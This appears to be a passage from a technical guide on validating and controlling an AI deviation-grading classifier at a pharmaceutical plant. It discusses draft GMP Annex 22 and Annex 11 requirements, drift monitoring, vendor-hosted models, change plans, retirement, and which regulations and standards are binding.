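A statement for the deviation classifier could be as short as this:

> The classifier reads the operator's report of a new deviation in the sterile filling hall at Plant A and proposes a grade of minor, major or critical. Quality assurance specialists who have qualified on this tool use the proposal as one input when they grade the deviation. The classifier accepts reports in English on the standard form, with an equipment number. Nobody has tested it on reports from packaging, the laboratory or contractors. If a report names a batch, the specialist enters a grade before the software displays the proposal. If the two grades differ, a second specialist decides. The software displays "undecided" if the score is below 0.98 for "minor" or below 0.80 for the other grades. No grade takes effect until a specialist selects it. Nobody may use the classifier to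 close a deviation or leave one out of the Qualified Person's file, to release or reject a batch, or to rate employees. This statement covers model version 2.3, with frozen parameters. Any other use or version needs an approved change.

An inspector could find records that prove most of these sentences false, such as a report from packaging that passed through the tool, or a grade that took effect with no specialist's name beside it. "The tool supports quality decisions under appropriate human oversight" can't be checked this way because it is too vague for any particular record to contradict it.

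The statement describes how people grade deviations, with the model as only one part of that process. In its *Submission of comments on Annex 11 Computerised Systems*, ISPE asked regulators for the same emphasis in system requirements, so that they describe the business process rather than the software's functions. This matters more than usual for an AI tool, because a functional description such as "assigns one of three labels to free text" would still be correct if the specialists were removed from the process.

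Prohibitions work better when the software enforces them than when they are only written in a document. Under Annex 11, for example, the system should allow only Qualified Persons to certify batches for release. The plant can enforce other prohibitions similarly, by denying the classifier's account permission to close files and by having the software reject reports from outside the filling hall. The ban on rating employees is harder to enforce technically, because a manager could export the log and count each technician's deviations, but restricting who can export it would help.

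### Selection, testing and release

Before buying a model, the plant has to find out whether the supplier can provide the evidence the plant will need later. PIC/S would require the plant to have and review the documentation specified in draft Annex 22, whether it built the model itself or bought it. A supplier that withholds its test results as trade secrets is therefore a poor choice for a critical use, even if its demonstration went well.

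Under the draft, the test plan contains a summary of the intended use, the metrics and acceptance criteria, a reference to the test data, a script with every step, and the method for calculating the metrics. The plant approves the plan before testing starts. If it leaves out some of the test data or misses a criterion, it has to investigate and justify that. Afterwards it keeps the test data and, where relevant, the physical objects, which on the vial line would be cracked vials.

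Keeping the test data makes retesting easy, but choosing between versions on the same data can overstate how well the chosen one performs. Suppose a supplier offers ten versions of a classifier, each of which correctly recognises 90% of serious deviations overall, and the plant picks whichever scores best on the same 50 serious cases. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the winner will score about 96% on average, with the extra six points due to luck. This effect justifies the draft's requirement to record how many times the firm has used each set of test data. A plant that compares many versions should retest the one it chooses on deviations that played no part in the choice.

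The plant can also run the classifier for a few weeks, logging its proposals without showing them to the specialists. This tests the tool on live reports before its proposals can influence the specialists' grades.

PIC/S's draft revision of *Annex 11* would require firms to complete validation before they use a system, but it would allow conditional approval if a documented assessment concludes that the remaining faults will not affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity. An unfinished report layout might meet that condition. If a classifier has missed its criterion for serious deviations, it would not qualify, and a plan to monitor it closely would not replace the missing evidence.

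### Clauses 10.1 to 10.4 of draft Annex 22

Four clauses of the draft deal with keeping the running tool in the state the plant tested. They cover the model, the software around it, the process people follow and the incoming data.

Clause 10.1 covers change control, the formal assessment and approval of a change before it is made. The firm would put the model, the system and the whole process it assists under change control before deployment. It would then document any change to them, evaluate whether the model needs a new test, and have to fully justify a decision not to retest. The clause also covers changes to physical objects that the model uses as input. If purchasing switches to a slightly bluer glass, the vial classifier may need a retest even though its software is unchanged. For the deviation classifier, a similar change might be a new report form that replaces free text with drop-down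 lists.

This goes much further than the current text. *Change Control for Computerised Systems* calls Annex 11 "rather modest" on the subject, since it requires only that firms make changes in a controlled manner under a defined procedure. Annex 15, on validation, adds that when a planned change may affect product quality, firms should assess its effect on the validated status.

Under clause 10.2, on configuration control, the firm would need effective measures to detect unauthorised changes. Software can compute a fingerprint of the model file each day and compare it with the approved one. But the threshold and the rule that hides the proposal usually sit outside that file, so the plant could also send 100 old reports through the whole system every morning. A deterministic classifier should return exactly the grades and scores of the day before. (The plant should not take these reports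 from the protected test data.)

Clause 10.3 would have the firm regularly monitor the model's performance on the metrics it used in testing. The draft gives the example of a deteriorating lamp. Measuring performance requires correct answers, and in deviation grading these arrive late or never. Specialists therefore have to keep grading a sample of reports, without seeing the tool's proposals, for as long as the tool is in use. This blind grading is the most expensive part of the arrangement and probably the first that a busy department would drop.

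Under clause 10.4, the firm would check regularly that the input data still fall within the intended use. It would also define metrics for drift, a change in input data or performance after a model was tested. The clause does not include a specific metric. Lenders have long used the population stability index for credit scores. It is the sum of (*now* − *then*) × ln(*now* / *then*) over all categories of input, where *then* and *now* are a category's earlier and current shares. Suppose that during testing 50% of reports concerned equipment, 30% glass and 20% environmental alarms, and that the shares are now 50%, 15% and 35%. The index is 0 + 0.104 + 0.084, or about 0.19. By convention, lenders treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major shift.

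A small plant should not copy those limits. If it sorts forty reports a month into ten categories and compares them with 1,000 test reports, chance alone will produce an index of around 0.2. With 800 reports a month, the figure is about 0.02. A plant with few deviations needs to use fewer categories or collect reports over a longer period.

The model can become worse without input drift, and drift alone doesn't prove that it has. If the firm revises its grading procedure so that any glass defect counts as at least major, the incoming reports will look the same as before, but the model's "minor" grades for chipped vials will all be wrong. Only change control would catch this in advance, if whoever revises the procedure knows that a model learned from the old one.

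### Events that reopen the boundary

Scheduled reviews alone are too slow to catch some changes. Under Annex 11, firms should periodically evaluate a system's functions, deviations, incidents, upgrades, performance and security. Many do this yearly, but an event may invalidate the evidence the day after a review. A firm can decide in advance which events will require it to revisit the risk assessment, and what the tool may do in the meantime.

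| Event | What may have changed | Until the firm has reassessed the use |
|---|---|---|
| New site | Vocabulary, equipment, and what counts as serious | No proposals at the new site |
| New product | Defects that the training data never included | Specialists grade its deviations unaided |
| Model update | Any output, including grades that used to be right | Stay on the old version |
| Rising override rate | The model, the reports, the reviewers or the grading procedure | Hide all proposals and compare them with blind grades |
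| Overrides falling to zero | Reviewers may have stopped checking | Plant errors and count how many reviewers find |

Bhandari's client learned why the first row matters after its packaging site was misgraded. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the client now requires a formal change and an assessment before the tool is used at any site it was not trained on. This requirement takes one sentence in a procedure, and it would have made someone ask beforehand whether the model suited packaging.

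The log shows how often reviewers override the tool by changing its proposal, but this rate is hard to interpret. Suppose specialists review 40 deviations a day and usually change 4% of the proposals, or about 16 in two working weeks. If they change 32, the model may be getting worse, but two new specialists with stricter views would have the same effect. Experienced staff can distinguish the two causes by blind grading.

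An override rate of zero is the more dangerous signal because it looks like success. If reviewers usually override 4% of proposals, there is a 20% chance that they will override none of the forty in a day, so one such day isn't evidence of a change. The chance of 100 in a row without an override is under 2%. Either the model is performing better, which a frozen model can do only if the reports have become easier, or the reviewers are approving proposals without looking. The firm can find out which within days by planting errors. If the reviewers no longer find them, the firm should treat the grades as autonomous decisions until reviewers are catching errors again.

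### Models that a supplier hosts

Everything so far assumes that the plant can keep the model from changing. Many AI features now run on a supplier's servers, and the supplier may replace the model without changing the product's name. Often the quality software vendor rents its language model from another company and may learn of an update no earlier than the plant does.

The usual defence is version pinning, in which the plant or its vendor requests one dated version of the model and gets that version until the supplier withdraws it. Pinning doesn't prevent every change, because suppliers retire old versions, sometimes within a year or so, and the vendor can change its own instructions to the model, its filters and its search index while the pinned model stays the same. The morning run of old reports covers all these layers. It detects changes less clearly for a language model, since most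 of the deployments that Suzuki tested gave varying labels for some identical requests, so the plant first has to measure how often the labels vary when nothing has changed.

The rest has to come from the contract. Annex 11 already requires a formal agreement with clear responsibilities, and it treats the firm's own IT department like an outside supplier. In a concept paper for the revision, PIC/S proposed that expectations for critical systems in the cloud should go beyond the existence of an agreement. The draft Annex 11 accordingly lists what a contract with a service provider should cover:

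- the release process for new versions, and the plant's chance to test them before release
- regular and incident reporting, with agreed response times
- conditions for audits
- support during inspections, if the plant requests it
- an exit strategy that leaves the plant in control of its data

For an AI tool, the plant should add to its vendor contract a notice period long enough for a retest (three months, say), a written definition of "new version" that includes changes to instructions and filters, and access to the old version while it tests the new one. It should also check whether the vendor has the same terms with the company that runs the model, because the vendor can't give notice of changes it isn't told about.

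Under the draft, the manufacturer "remains fully responsible" for work that a vendor or service provider does. It must be able to explain the documentation from its own facility, though a supplier may help. In comments to EMA, the industry federation EFPIA had asked whether a supplier could fulfil an inspection request on a manufacturer's behalf, and warned that making this mandatory could be difficult for suppliers. The practitioner blog article *Data Governance Systems* reports that draft Chapter 4 of the GMP guide would add reviews of service providers' data management, with a frequency based on risk.

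Audit rights are the weakest part of this in practice. A medium-sized medicines maker can audit the firm that sells it a QMS, but it has little hope of auditing a large AI company because its business is negligible to that company. EMA seems aware of the problem, since it asked experts for its summer workshop on Annex 22 how manufacturers could keep qualifying suppliers, seeing changes and obtaining independent audits in cloud-based AI supply chains. It also asked what risks arise when guardrails run outside the manufacturer's control.

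Until this problem has a good solution, the plant can choose uses that suit the contract's terms on model changes. A hosted model that may change without notice can suggest search terms to an investigator who also searches by other means. It shouldn't propose grades, because the version the plant tested may no longer be the one running. If the plant still wants a language model for grading, it can run one with published parameters on its own servers and decide when to update it. Draft Annex 22 would still exclude that model from critical applications.

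### Changes approved in advance

A full change procedure for every retraining is slow, so a firm may never update a model even as it gets worse every month. A predetermined change plan is meant to avoid this by specifying in advance the change and the tests that the new version must pass. US device law has let FDA approve such plans since 2022. The maker describes the planned modifications, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect the device's benefits and risks. Once FDA approves the plan, the maker may make those modifications without a new application.

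That law covers AI in the medical device itself. No regulator approves such plans for a classifier in a plant's QMS, and draft Annex 22 doesn't mention them, but the plant can still write one under its own change control. For example, the quality department could authorise quarterly retraining on new reports from the same filling hall, with the same three grades, and allow the new version to replace the old one if it recognises at least as many serious deviations in reports not used to train either version. The plant would still document and test each update, but it wouldn't have to debate each time whether to update and which test to use.

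This kind of retraining is compatible with the draft's requirement for static models, because version 2.4 is frozen, passes its test and replaces version 2.3 on a known date. A model that adjusts itself after every override is dynamic, and the draft would exclude it from critical applications, with or without a plan. ISPE wants regulators to allow dynamic models in these applications if firms evaluate them rigorously and keep them under control. Nobody has yet explained convincingly how a plant would test a model that keeps changing during use.

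A change plan cannot widen the intended use. It should not authorise a new site, a lower acceptance criterion or a switch from proposing grades to recording them, because the evidence for those changes doesn't exist when the firm signs the plan. It also cannot give software a decision that the law reserves for a person. If the marketing authorisation describes a method that the model performs, such as a release test, the firm may need the regulator's approval for a change, however carefully it planned that change.

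### Retirement

Firms tend to plan a tool's introduction in detail but leave its retirement to IT. US rules require firms to keep batch records for at least a year after the batch expires, so people may question a grade long after the classifier is retired. Under Annex 11, firms should check that archived data remain accessible, readable and intact, and test that they can still retrieve the data after relevant changes to the system. A plant that owned the model can archive the file and rerun a disputed case, but if a supplier hosted the model, only the log will remain, and it has to make sense without the software.

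The plant also has to close the tool's account, correct the inventory and decide who grades deviations from the next morning. Specialists who have spent three years confirming the tool's proposals may need practice at grading unaided. If the plant kept the blind sample going, it can tell from the results how much practice they need.

### Guides and standards, and whom they bind

Several texts promise help with all this, and suppliers like to cite them in one breath, as if they had equal force.

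| Text | What it adds | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US CGMP regulations | Approval by the quality unit, checks on computer input and output | Makers of drugs for the US market, as law |
| EU GMP Annex 11 (2011) | Inventory, supplier agreements, periodic evaluation | Formally guidance on binding GMP rules; inspectors apply it |
| Draft Annex 22 | Test data, change, configuration, performance and drift controls for models | Nobody yet |
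| ISPE GAMP guide on AI (July 2025) | Working methods for each stage of the life cycle | Nobody |
| EMA-FDA principles (January 2026) | Assessment of person and tool together | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | A company-wide management system for AI | Only firms that commit to it |

The GAMP guide is the most practical for an engineer. It takes the life cycle ISPE has long taught for conventional software, from concept to retirement, and applies it to systems that contain a trained model. The additions Kantor described, on governing training data and checking performance with live data, add detail where draft Annex 22 has little. The guide builds on GAMP 5, which is more general. Scilife, a vendor of quality software, is about right to count GAMP 5 among the industry good practice that supports the binding rules until Annex 22 applies.

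EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) sets out ten short principles, issued jointly with FDA, that cover manufacturing despite the title. Most restate familiar expectations, such as a clear context of use, traceable data, and scheduled monitoring to deal with data drift. The eighth goes further than draft Annex 22 because firms would evaluate "the complete system including human-AI interactions". Under the draft, firms would monitor the operator but run the acceptance test on the model. The tenth calls for plain-language information for users on performance, limitations and updates, which for the classifier could be half a page beside the grading screen. The principles contain no thresholds or methods, and the law firm McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* (2026) notes that they are not formal industry guidance.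 They do suggest what the agencies may ask for next. According to EMA's June minutes, the two agencies are also preparing a shared glossary of about 50 AI terms.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the organisation as a whole: an AI policy, assigned roles, risk assessments, assessments of how AI systems affect people and society, internal audits and management reviews. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets them. A medicines maker already does much of this for its products, but the standard could still help it find AI uses that its QMS does not cover. A supplier's certificate is modest evidence of orderly management, but it is not evidence that the supplier's classifier can recognise a serious deviation. GMP rules do not incorporate ISO/IEC 42001 the way the US device regulation incorporates ISO 13485.

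The table separates binding from voluntary documents, but a voluntary document can become binding in practice. If a plant's own procedure adopts the GAMP guide, an inspector can hold the plant to that procedure. Guidance can also become law. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* (2026) reports that GMP for veterinary medicines, including an annex on computerised systems, became directly applicable EU law on 16 July 2026, with "should" changed to "shall". Makers of human medicines still work under the older arrangement.

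### When paperwork grows without improving control

An obvious objection is that all this produces documents without ensuring control. Purolea had procedures and specifications that nobody had checked. A plant with twenty AI uses and eight documents for each would have 160 to maintain, and the work would fall to the same specialists who are supposed to be reading deviations. Language models make this worse because they can write a plausible risk assessment in a minute, so a thick file no longer shows even that someone spent time on the question.

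The complaint is justified for much of what firms write, but that doesn't make the records useless. The cases in which something went wrong show which ones are needed. Bhandari's client needed its logged grades and one line of change control, and more signatures on each file would not have helped.

A firm can test each statement in its documents by asking which setting, permission, alarm or count would differ if the statement were false. "Only specialists select grades" corresponds to an account permission, which someone can try to bypass. "The model performs at least as well as unaided specialists" corresponds to the blind sample. If a statement has no such counterpart, the firm can usually delete it. The firm should still keep a few records that fail this test, above all the log, because they become useful only after something goes wrong.

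The amount of documentation can also depend on the risk. Under Annex 11, firms can base the extent of validation on a documented risk assessment, and the draft revision would allow alternative practices that give the same or better control. A language model that drafts slides for a refresher course needs a line in the inventory and a named person who checks the slides. The classifier needs all eight records, but the first four fit on three or four pages. Nobody appears to have measured whether plants with fuller AI documentation make fewer mistakes, so a quality manager should choose ten more blind grades a week over another approval form if there is only room for one.
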